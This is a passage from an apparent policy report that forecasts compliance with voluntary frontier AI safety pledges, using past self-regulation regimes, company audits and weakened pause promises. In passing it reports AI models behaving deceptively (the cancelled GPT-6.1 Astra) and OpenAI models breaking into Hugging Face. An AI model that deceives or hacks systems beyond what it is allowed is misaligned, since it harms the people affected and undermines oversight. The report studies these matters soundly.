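| Regime | Behavioural compliance: range and middle | Evidence | Publish and assess: d, w | Withhold or halt: d, w |
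| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone treaty | 90–100%, 95% | CFC phase-out, less the CFC-11 cheating | 1.1, 0.725 | 1.6, 0.600 |
| Tanker treaty | 50–98%, 74% | Lowest discharge estimate, highest equipment figure | 1.7, 0.575 | 2.6, 0.350 |
| Chemical weapons treaty | 90–100%, 95% | No known commercial weapons plant | 1.6, 0.600 | 2.7, 0.325 |
| Nuclear plant safety | 80–100%, 90% | Judged from shutdowns and federal inspections | 1.6, 0.600 | 2.7, 0.325 |
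| Chip-factory gases | 80–100%, 90% | Target beaten, by the industry's own figures | 1.0, 0.750 | 1.7, 0.575 |
| Car emissions | 73% | Share of the promised cut by European carmakers | 1.4, 0.650 | 1.7, 0.575 |
| DNA screening | 5–80%, 43% | 2 of 38 test orders caught; expert estimate of orders screened | 1.0, 0.750 | 1.7, 0.575 |
| Infant formula | 45–68%, 57% | Scores of the two best companies, 2018 and 2021 | 1.4, 0.650 | 1.3, 0.675 |
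| Online hate speech | 40–90%, 65% | Worst and best rounds for review within 24 hours | 0.4, 0.900 | 1.5, 0.625 |
| Responsible Care | 25–75%, 50% | Judged from better safety and worse pollution | 1.4, 0.650 | 2.1, 0.475 |

The weighted average of the middle rates gives an implied behavioural rate of 73% for promises to publish and assess, and 71% for promises to withhold or halt.

The hate speech code is plausibly the closest match for the AI commitments on publishing and assessing. Several of the same companies signed both, and in both cases outsiders can see the promise and sample the results but can't see how the company reached them. The infant formula code is the closest match for the commitments on withholding. Formula makers had to give up profitable marketing while competitors could carry on, and outsiders missed much of what they did.

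Formal compliance is much less informative because it was high in all eight regimes with a usable record. About 90% of chemical plants probably filed correct declarations, roughly 95% of tankers had their certificates in order, and reporting under the ozone treaty was about 98% complete. In the other five (nuclear safety, chip factories, cars, hate speech and Responsible Care), companies did nearly all the paperwork, partly because there was so little of it. The implied formal rate is 98% for both profiles, and no choice of weights could push it below 90%.

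That rate is probably too optimistic for frontier AI. Only twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a framework ten months after the deadline. In several older regimes, someone could force a company to do its paperwork, such as a port inspector or an association that made it a condition of membership. In others, an association reported on behalf of its members. Under the Seoul commitments, each company is supposed to write its own framework without anyone making it do so.

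### How far the result moves

The implied rates depend heavily on the compliance rates and on how the calculation uses them, but barely on the features or their importance.

| Test | Publish and assess | Closest regime | Withhold or halt | Closest regime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five features | 73% | Hate speech | 71% | Formula |
| Without producers | 73% | Hate speech | 71% | Formula |
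| Without substitutes | 72% | Hate speech | 72% | Hate speech |
| Without cost | 73% | Hate speech | 71% | Four-way tie |
| Without observability | 73% | Hate speech | 71% | Formula |
| Without pace | 73% | Hate speech | 72% | Formula |
| Cost and observability count double | 73% | Hate speech | 72% | Formula |
| Without the ozone treaty | 70% | Hate speech | 68% | Formula |
| Closest regime only | 65% | Hate speech | 57% | Formula |
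| Closest three regimes only | 66% | Hate speech | 72% | Formula |
| Cars and formula count as 0% | 60% | Hate speech | 56% | Formula |
| Low end of every rate | 57% | Hate speech | 56% | Formula |
| High end of every rate | 88% | Hate speech | 87% | Formula |

The hate speech code is always the closest match for publishing and assessing. It would still be closest if any one of the AI scores moved by a point, because it differs from the AI profile by two points in total and the next closest regimes differ by five. The match between withholding and formula is weaker. If substitutes don't count, the hate speech code replaces formula as the closest match, and if cost doesn't count, formula ties with the hate speech code, chip factories and DNA screening.

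The car and formula figures inflate the average because both give partial credit, even though the carmakers missed their target and no formula maker fully followed its code. Partial credit makes sense for testing, which a company can do more or less thoroughly. It makes less sense for withholding a model, because a company that releases a model it promised to withhold has completely broken its promise. The 56% in the row that counts both codes as failures is therefore fairer for the withholding profile than 71%.

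The method has a more serious problem with promises to withhold. The withholding profile is less favourable to compliance than all ten regimes on substitutes, cost, observability and pace. A weighted average can't fall below the lowest rate that goes into it, so it will almost certainly overstate compliance with these promises. The distance measure also doesn't account for direction, so a regime much more favourable to compliance than frontier AI still contributes its high rate to the average.

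A rough way to allow for direction is to add up each regime's five scores and see whether the total predicts compliance. The totals for the ten regimes run from 10 to 15, and each additional point is associated with a compliance rate about 5.6 percentage points higher on average. A straight line fitted to the ten regimes predicts 80% compliance for promises to publish and assess, which total 13, and 39% for promises to withhold, which total 5.5. The line explains only about a quarter of the variation between regimes, and 5.5 is far below any past total, so the margin of error around 39% spans nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. The 39% is useful mainly because it agrees in direction with the theory of deep and shallow commitments.

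### Other people's choice of analogue

Earlier work on AI governance has mostly used different cases, and nearly all of it includes nuclear technology. Simpson and colleagues drew four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation, and used them to make five recommendations for industry groups and two for regulators. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* covered nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. A RAND study looked at seven American security regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries.

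*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), another RAND study, comes closest to a scoring exercise. It compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering by giving each a yes or no on four traits. Vermeer chose these technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI the way the world governs them.

| Trait | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
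| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Two of the traits overlap with the five features, since high barriers resemble producer concentration and physical assets are easier to observe. Vermeer left out the cost of compliance and the pace of change because he was asking which governance model might suit AI, not how often companies would comply. He concluded that none of the four models is a perfect match and that the best one depends on how AI develops. The nuclear model becomes more relevant if AI needs vast resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor, while genetic engineering is a better guide if powerful AI becomes cheap and widely available.

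One of Vermeer's cases challenges the set of ten. In the 1970s, leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they understood the risks. One of the scientists involved later wrote that the halt was "universally observed in academic and industrial research centres". About 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed safety rules, after which the research resumed. The withholding profile concerns this kind of promise, and researchers kept it. However, they formed a small community that agreed about the danger, the halt was temporary, and there was no gene-editing industry with billions in revenue to lose. If the halt counted as an eleventh regime with perfect compliance and the same weight as the ozone treaty, it would raise the implied rate for withholding from 71% to 74%. Researchers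 complied less well with a later norm. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited in violation of his country's rules, and other researchers who knew of his work had not stopped him.

Nuclear power is a poor match for frontier AI on the five features. Among the ten regimes, nuclear plant safety is tied for second-least similar to the promises to publish and assess, and tied for least similar to the promises to withhold. Reactors change slowly, and federal inspectors can enter the plants. Aviation would probably score about the same, since aircraft stay in service for decades and crashes are public.

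People who favour the nuclear analogy are usually thinking of a shared fear of one disaster, which none of the five features captures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares frontier AI's risks to the Three Mile Island accident because they are rare, catastrophic and likely to damage the whole industry's reputation. It calls nuclear power an unusually effective case of self-regulation. This shared fear probably does give companies a reason to comply, but adding it as a sixth feature would not make nuclear power the closest match. Even if nuclear power matched AI exactly on that feature and the hate speech code differed by the full four points, the hate speech code would still differ from the publishing profile by 6 points in total, compared with 8 for nuclear power.

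An analogy can also be useful without being close. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found agreement among them that AI differs from nuclear technology in important ways, including its basis in software, its speed and the dominance of private companies. It also found that the comparison gave people a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry between states, helped them warn against policies that had failed, and made radical proposals easier to discuss. Forecasting compliance requires a closer match than these uses do, so Hatz's defence of the nuclear analogy doesn't extend to using nuclear power's good record as a base rate for AI.

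*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements between governments. One of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, is like the promise to withhold because it is a pledge of restraint with no inspections. The Soviet Union secretly broke it until defectors revealed the programme. The convention is not in the set of ten because the main offender was a government, but it shows how long a breach can last when observability is close to zero.

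### Ten chosen cases and judged scores

A sceptic could say that ten hand-picked regimes and judged scores can't justify a figure like 73%, and that the decimal places in the weights make guesses look like measurements. Much of this is right. The chip-factory pledge and the DNA screening code have the same scores on all five features, yet their compliance rates are 90% and 43%. A forecast for any single regime must be at least as uncertain as that 47-point gap. The ranges of 57–88% and 56–87% are too narrow because they reflect only uncertainty about the past rates.

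The result changes little when features are dropped, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the weights for publishing and assessing lie between 0.575 and 0.75, so every version of the calculation is close to a simple average of the same ten rates, which is 73%. The tests show that biased scores would have little effect on the answer, but also that weighting regimes by resemblance, as measured here, adds little to a forecast that treats all ten alike.

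The choice of cases matters more. In *The Global Warming Alarm*, Green and Armstrong applied their method to climate change. They selected 26 earlier alarms about environmental disasters caused by people, judged that none of the forecasts behind them had been accurate, and predicted that alarm over global warming would turn out the same way. Because the list contained only alarms they judged false, it could produce no other forecast. The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but called its execution "disturbingly flawed" in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013).

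The ten regimes here include clear failures as well as successes, but they probably still lean towards success. A wider and less selective sample, the RSPB's review of voluntary schemes, points to a lower rate. Only 36% of the schemes it could assess avoided a low score for meeting their targets. That figure is a share of schemes, while the implied rate of 73% measures how fully companies complied, so the two can't be averaged. Still, the gap suggests that 73% is more likely too high than too low.

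Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, describe a trade-off in the size of a reference class. A large class includes less comparable cases, while a small one lets a few unusual cases skew the forecast. They criticise both Green and Armstrong's procedure and Lovallo and colleagues' for relying on a subjective choice of cases. Their own method avoids that choice by matching each company with others that had, for example, a similar profit margin. With records of 21,808 American companies from 1950 to 2019, they could check which characteristics predicted later sales growth, and past profit margins did particularly well, but ten regimes are too few for such a check.

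One advantage of scoring over an unstructured comparison is that people can dispute the scores one at a time. Somebody who thinks frontier AI is like nuclear power has to say which scores are wrong, or which feature is missing and how much it should count. Green and Armstrong recommend using at least five experts. If five experts on these industries scored the regimes separately, without seeing the compliance rates, the spread of their scores would show how much the result depends on who does the scoring.

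## Audits of what AI companies did with their pledges

AI companies have been making safety promises to governments since 2023, and several groups have checked how the companies followed through. Nearly all of these groups relied on documents the companies chose to publish. None could inspect a company from the inside, as INPO's inspectors do at nuclear plants, so the audits measure formal compliance much better than behavioural compliance.

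### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights, label AI-generated content and report publicly what their models could do, but the White House set up no way to check whether they did.

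Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the commitments' own words. For weight security, for example, they asked whether a company had described its cybersecurity for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could reach the weights. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team used only material that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports.

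The average score was 53%. (Different versions of the paper give 52–54%.) OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

| Companies | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Seven that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| Eight that signed in September 2023 | 45% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74% |
| Ten non-members | 41% |

Every member of the Forum outscored every non-member. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared non-public information with the government. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

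A company could keep its promise and still score zero, because the researchers gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company with excellent security that never describes it gets the same zero as a company with no security. A careful company also has the most reason to keep quiet about security, since a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure must be possible. The 17% is therefore a disclosure rate. The companies' actual behaviour could even be worse than it suggests, because the researchers accepted their documents without checking them.

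Some scores depend on whether a commitment applied to a company. The average for labelling AI-generated images and audio was 92%, but half the companies made no models that generate either and passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. The average for securing model weights was instead lowered by companies that mostly don't develop models, which scored zero for not explaining how they protect weights. The researchers also gave credit when a company's actions conflicted. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

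Ten of the sixteen companies also signed the Seoul commitments. The eight that have published a safety framework averaged 67.5% on the White House commitments, and the two that haven't, IBM and Inflection AI, averaged 45%. A company's record on one pledge may therefore help predict its record on the next. But ten companies is a small sample, and IBM outscored both Cohere and Nvidia, which have published frameworks.

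### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul deadline was 10 February 2025. That month the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included Meta, which had published a framework shortly before the deadline, so they were a mix of companies that had published nothing and companies whose documents left something out.

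A simpler measure is whether a company has published a framework at all. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the twelve signatories that had and the eight that had not. Six of the eight had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (Z.ai). IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had released a safety framework for on-device AI, but METR counted neither as a framework for managing severe risks.

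Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so seventeen signatories still had to write one. Nine of the seventeen (53%) had done so by December 2025. The pledge's deadline probably helped. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies had announced over half of the frameworks in 2025, so at most two of the nine appeared in the seven months after the summit.

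*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a conference paper from June 2026, still found eight signatories without a framework. At the end of the year, the number with a framework is probably the same or slightly higher, because new laws put little pressure on those eight. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, but most of the eight are foreign, small or not building frontier models.

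Formal compliance is about 60% by number of companies but much higher by share of frontier development, since all five of the developers with the most computing power have published frameworks. DNA screening has a similar gap between the share of companies that comply and the share of orders they handle. The eight companies without frameworks matter little if only the most advanced models can cause severe harm, but they matter more if a model several months behind the leaders can too.

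### American, Chinese and European signatories

Publication differs sharply by country.

| Home of signatory | Published a framework | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 9 of 11 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | 0 of 3 | Zhipu AI (Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI |
| European Union | 0 of 1 | Mistral AI |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 of 2 | Technology Innovation Institute |
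| Canada | 1 of 1 | – |

Chinese developers must also follow domestic rules. Since 2023, companies have had to register their models and pass a security assessment, which mostly concerns content and ordinary security, before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. The seventeen companies that signed China's own voluntary commitments in December 2024 promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A July 2025 revision also covers the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, has reportedly tested its models' ability to hack and to copy themselves, but it hasn't published the results. A Chinese company probably gains little by meeting a deadline set by Britain and South Korea when its own government sets different requirements.

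The difference between formal and behavioural compliance is especially hard to judge in China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), for example, reported in December 2025 that Z.ai had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk. Z.ai's chief executive has also signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which no corporate leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind has done. But by June 2026 the company still had no public framework.

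Mistral is the only European signatory, so it can't represent Europe as a whole, but its case shows how pledges overlap. It has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the riskiest models to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. So Mistral may have shown regulators a document that the public hasn't seen. Meta, by contrast, published its framework but declined to sign the EU code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

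### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish a framework and still commit itself to very little. Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, tested for this by comparing the twelve frameworks with established risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They scored each company on 65 criteria and supported each score with quotations and a suggestion for improvement.

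Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion. For example, if company A scored 60% for its thresholds and 0% for its audits, and company B scored 10% and 50%, both would average 30% with equal weights. A company with A's thresholds and B's audits would score 55%.

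A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve greatly by adopting rules that a competitor already accepts, which weakens any claim that such rules are impractical. Even that score is low because the best company did badly on some criteria.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
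| Governance: who decides, and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable | 17% | 39% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies used words such as "severe" without giving measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody had yet listed, and plans for a model that escapes its developers' control tended to describe open research questions. The highest scores were in governance, perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from older industries. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, but the median company scored 0%, and seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit.

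The 18% median is useful as a measure of how much a framework would constrain a company that followed it, and by that measure most frameworks constrain very little. Many companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions such as whether to pause. The median isn't a compliance rate, because a company could keep every promise it made in Seoul and still score poorly on the 65 criteria, which require much more. Stelling and colleagues also judged what companies wrote and couldn't check what they did.

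### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It covers more than documents, including the tests the companies ran on their latest flagship models. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company 35 questions, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, then graded each company from A to F in each area they reviewed.

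| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, December 2025 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
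| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | – | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03 points. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer between the two editions. xAI's drop is too large to explain this way.

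The institute is an advocacy group that wants stricter control of AI, and it chose the indicators and the panel. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Reviewers could weight the indicators within an area as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far they disagreed. But the institute published the evidence it gave them, and the ranking broadly agrees with the other audits. Anthropic came first in the Midas Project's grades and in Stelling and colleagues' scores, and second to OpenAI on the White House commitments. The order of the companies therefore seems more reliable than the grades, which depend on how much safety the reviewers think is enough.

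The panel found a wide gap between companies in how well they kept the promise to assess models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented their tests for dangerous capabilities and used outside testers. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including no data on whether its models could do AI research. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral offered almost nothing to review. Even at the leading companies, almost no independent reviewers had checked the safety tests, and no company had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm.

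OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. The reviewers criticised this, but no other company had disclosed anything on the subject. The others may have done better or worse, and a company can score lower on an index based on disclosure because it was more open.

The institute also recorded how far the seven Seoul signatories on its list had got with their frameworks. Two years after Seoul, Anthropic and Meta had "substantially implemented" theirs, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs, and Z.ai and Mistral had no frameworks. These descriptions seem to come mostly from the companies' own survey answers, so they are the weakest kind of evidence on behaviour.

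### Changing promises to stop

The Seoul promise that would cost companies the most money to keep is to stop developing or deploying a model if nothing can make it safe enough. In December 2025, METR checked which of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a model's development, deployment, or both.

| Conditions for halting | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Deployment and development | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
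| Deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Neither | Cohere |

Eight of the twenty signatories have no framework, and only six had put both halves of the promise into theirs. METR recorded whether a condition existed, but not how firm it was. Meta's was among the firmest. Meta wrote in its Frontier AI Framework that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". But it promised to protect such a model from theft only as far as this was "commercially practicable", which could excuse almost any failure to protect it.

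By the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, all four leading developers that signed these conditions had weakened or abandoned their promises to pause unilaterally, each in a different way.

- **Anthropic** released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The reviewers describe the change as replacing a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The company had published four further versions by November, according to METR.
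- **OpenAI** loosened its terms earlier, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It still requires safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capabilities, and during development for "Critical" ones, but one reviewer noted that it can adjust these requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
- **Google DeepMind** had attached a condition by February 2025, when it wrote that adopting its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The same reviewer judged that the company has since effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier versions. Its latest version dates from April 2026.
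- **Meta** replaced its framework in April 2026 with a longer one, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The reviewer found that Meta too had retreated on pausing, though the panel gave the new framework a better grade overall than the old one.

METR counted OpenAI's framework among those with halting conditions, while the Index's reviewer counted the same document as a retreat. Both are right, because OpenAI kept the condition and added a way around it. A tally of which frameworks contain a clause will miss this kind of weakening. The finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta retreated rests largely on one reviewer's reading, although the institute made it one of the Index's main conclusions.

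Google DeepMind explained its condition by arguing that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them. Olson's reasoning about agreements to hold back output gives this argument some force, but if every company waits for the others, nobody stops. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The institute points out that these offers would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. Nobody defined what would start or end a pause. In September the four biggest laboratories went further and endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

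The Seoul text lets companies change their approach as the science develops, but a rival's refusal to stop isn't a scientific development, so a promise to stop only if others do seems weaker than the one the companies signed. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had sometimes weakened a commitment without a clear justification. Without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company revised a commitment for good reason or simply backed away from it.

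New laws may have given companies another reason to promise less. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, so publishing a firm commitment is riskier than publishing a vague one. Nobody has shown that this risk influenced the 2026 revisions.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the Index as evidence that the voluntary system was eroding. That is true of the promises to pause but not of the frameworks as a whole, because the panel raised its framework grade for three companies, lowered it for two and left three unchanged. Anthropic's grade rose even though reviewers blamed its retreat for undermining other companies' frameworks, which shows that an average grade can rise while the most important promise weakens.

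### Companies that held back

Leading developers have sometimes restrained themselves regardless of what their frameworks required. In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. The model had found thousands of unknown security flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks for as little as $50 each. In June Anthropic released a version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended, citing national security.

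This is the closest known case to the Seoul promise. Anthropic found a dangerous capability, judged that it couldn't yet release the model safely, and waited. But it didn't stop developing the model or give up all its uses, and it found an acceptable substitute within about two months. The suspension also suggests that the government wasn't satisfied with Anthropic's judgement of when the model was safe to sell.

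OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September is weaker evidence, because the company's reasons were partly commercial. As of June, OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, but not the kind of deceptive behaviour the model showed. The company therefore probably acted on its general release standards, not because the model had crossed a threshold.

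Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run, announced in November, was probably the most expensive case. No incident preceded it, so it apparently wasn't a response to a threshold either. The company delayed the run even though it had given up its promise to pause unilaterally nine months earlier. Companies may thus show more or less restraint than their written promises suggest. Anthropic's managers could delay the run because they thought it wise, but without a binding promise they are free to choose differently next time.

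Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract over a limit unrelated to the Seoul commitments. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Index's reviewers still criticised Anthropic's other military work, and Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the model in one strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. Even a developer that insists on a limit may be unable to tell whether its customers respect it.

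## Forecasts for the Seoul commitments and later pledges

The audits of AI companies offer something to set beside each of the rates that the ten past regimes implied.

| Seoul promise | Implied by past regimes | Record so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a framework | 98% | 60% (12 of 20 signatories) |
| Assess models | 73%, or 65% from the closest regime | About 57%, among the seven signatories in the AI Safety Index |
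| Withhold or halt | 71%, 57% from the closest regime, or 39% from the trend line | 6 of 20 wrote both halves into a framework; 4 of the 6 had loosened them by mid-2026 |

The 57% is a rough judgement. It gives full credit to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which documented their tests and used outside testers, half credit to Meta and xAI, and none to Z.ai and Mistral. It may be too generous to OpenAI. In September 2026 the New York Times reported on company emails. According to Duball's summary, the emails showed staff raising security concerns and executives pressing for faster testing, months before OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Cutting OpenAI to half credit lowers the figure to 50%.

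### Twelve of twenty

With only twenty companies, the 60% rate could be partly luck. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion from a small sample, runs from 39% to 78%. The implied 98% is far outside it. Excluding the three companies that had frameworks before Seoul leaves 9 of 17, with an interval of 31% to 74%.

The formula wrongly assumes that the twenty signatories are random draws from a larger group and that each decided independently. Companies chose whether to sign, and the theory of adverse selection gives no guarantee that the careful ones were keenest. Their decisions also cluster by country, since nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework but only three of the nine others did. This clustering means the twenty provide less information than twenty independent companies would, so the true uncertainty is wider than 39% to 78%. The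 interval is useful for estimating how similar companies would treat a similar pledge, but it isn't needed to describe how these signatories behaved, because all twenty are in the count.

Most companies that missed the deadline had still not published a framework by December 2025. METR counted twelve published frameworks in its March 2025 edition, a month after the deadline, and still twelve in December.

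The structural comparison did worst on this promise, which looked like the easiest to forecast. The scoring has no feature for whether anyone makes companies complete their paperwork. The comparison did reasonably well on assessment, where the hate speech code implied 65%. On withholding, the weighted average was misleading because it put the costliest promise only two points below the cheap ones, while the cruder trend line got the direction right.

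### The pledges that followed Seoul

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, developers agreed to test models in more languages and cultural settings and to share anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on work. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these pledges contain no risk thresholds and no promise to withhold a model.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter than the Seoul commitments. It is a voluntary way to meet duties that the AI Act imposes on every developer selling in the EU, so a company that declines must still meet them another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The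 main change from Seoul is that a regulator receives each company's safety framework and can ask questions about it.

The White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord, followed on 29 September 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, according to Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, and reportedly went on to draft it. Six companies signed:

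- Anthropic (Dario Amodei)
- Google (Sundar Pichai)
- Meta (Mark Zuckerberg)
- Nvidia (Jensen Huang)
- OpenAI (Greg Brockman)
- xAI, now part of SpaceX (Elon Musk)

Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. All six signatories had also signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks.

The document is under 400 words long, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will each check that the monitoring works. An independent committee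 of the board will receive all their reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord asks for more than the Seoul commitments on who checks compliance, an area where the published frameworks were weak. It is less demanding on everything else, since it sets no thresholds, requires no publication and does not mention withholding a model.

It also had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

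| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a dated roadmap for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring basic internal standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

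The wording gets softer towards the end of the list. In the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to the standards but only "will aim" to hold the board meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

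The Dumfries House Principles, which LaCasse reported on 4 December, are the vaguest of the four. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them after King Charles invited AI companies and others to a meeting in Scotland two months earlier. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. The ten principles include keeping humans in control, protecting the environment and building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". It is unclear whether they bind anyone. This section includes no forecast for them because they set no dates or tests, so an outsider could hardly show that a company had broken one.

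### Arguments over the Joint Commitment

Critics mostly object that nobody enforces the agreement. According to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, and pointed out that an audit would not stop a model from hacking anyone. Musk, who signed the agreement, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), Congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the outside auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency.

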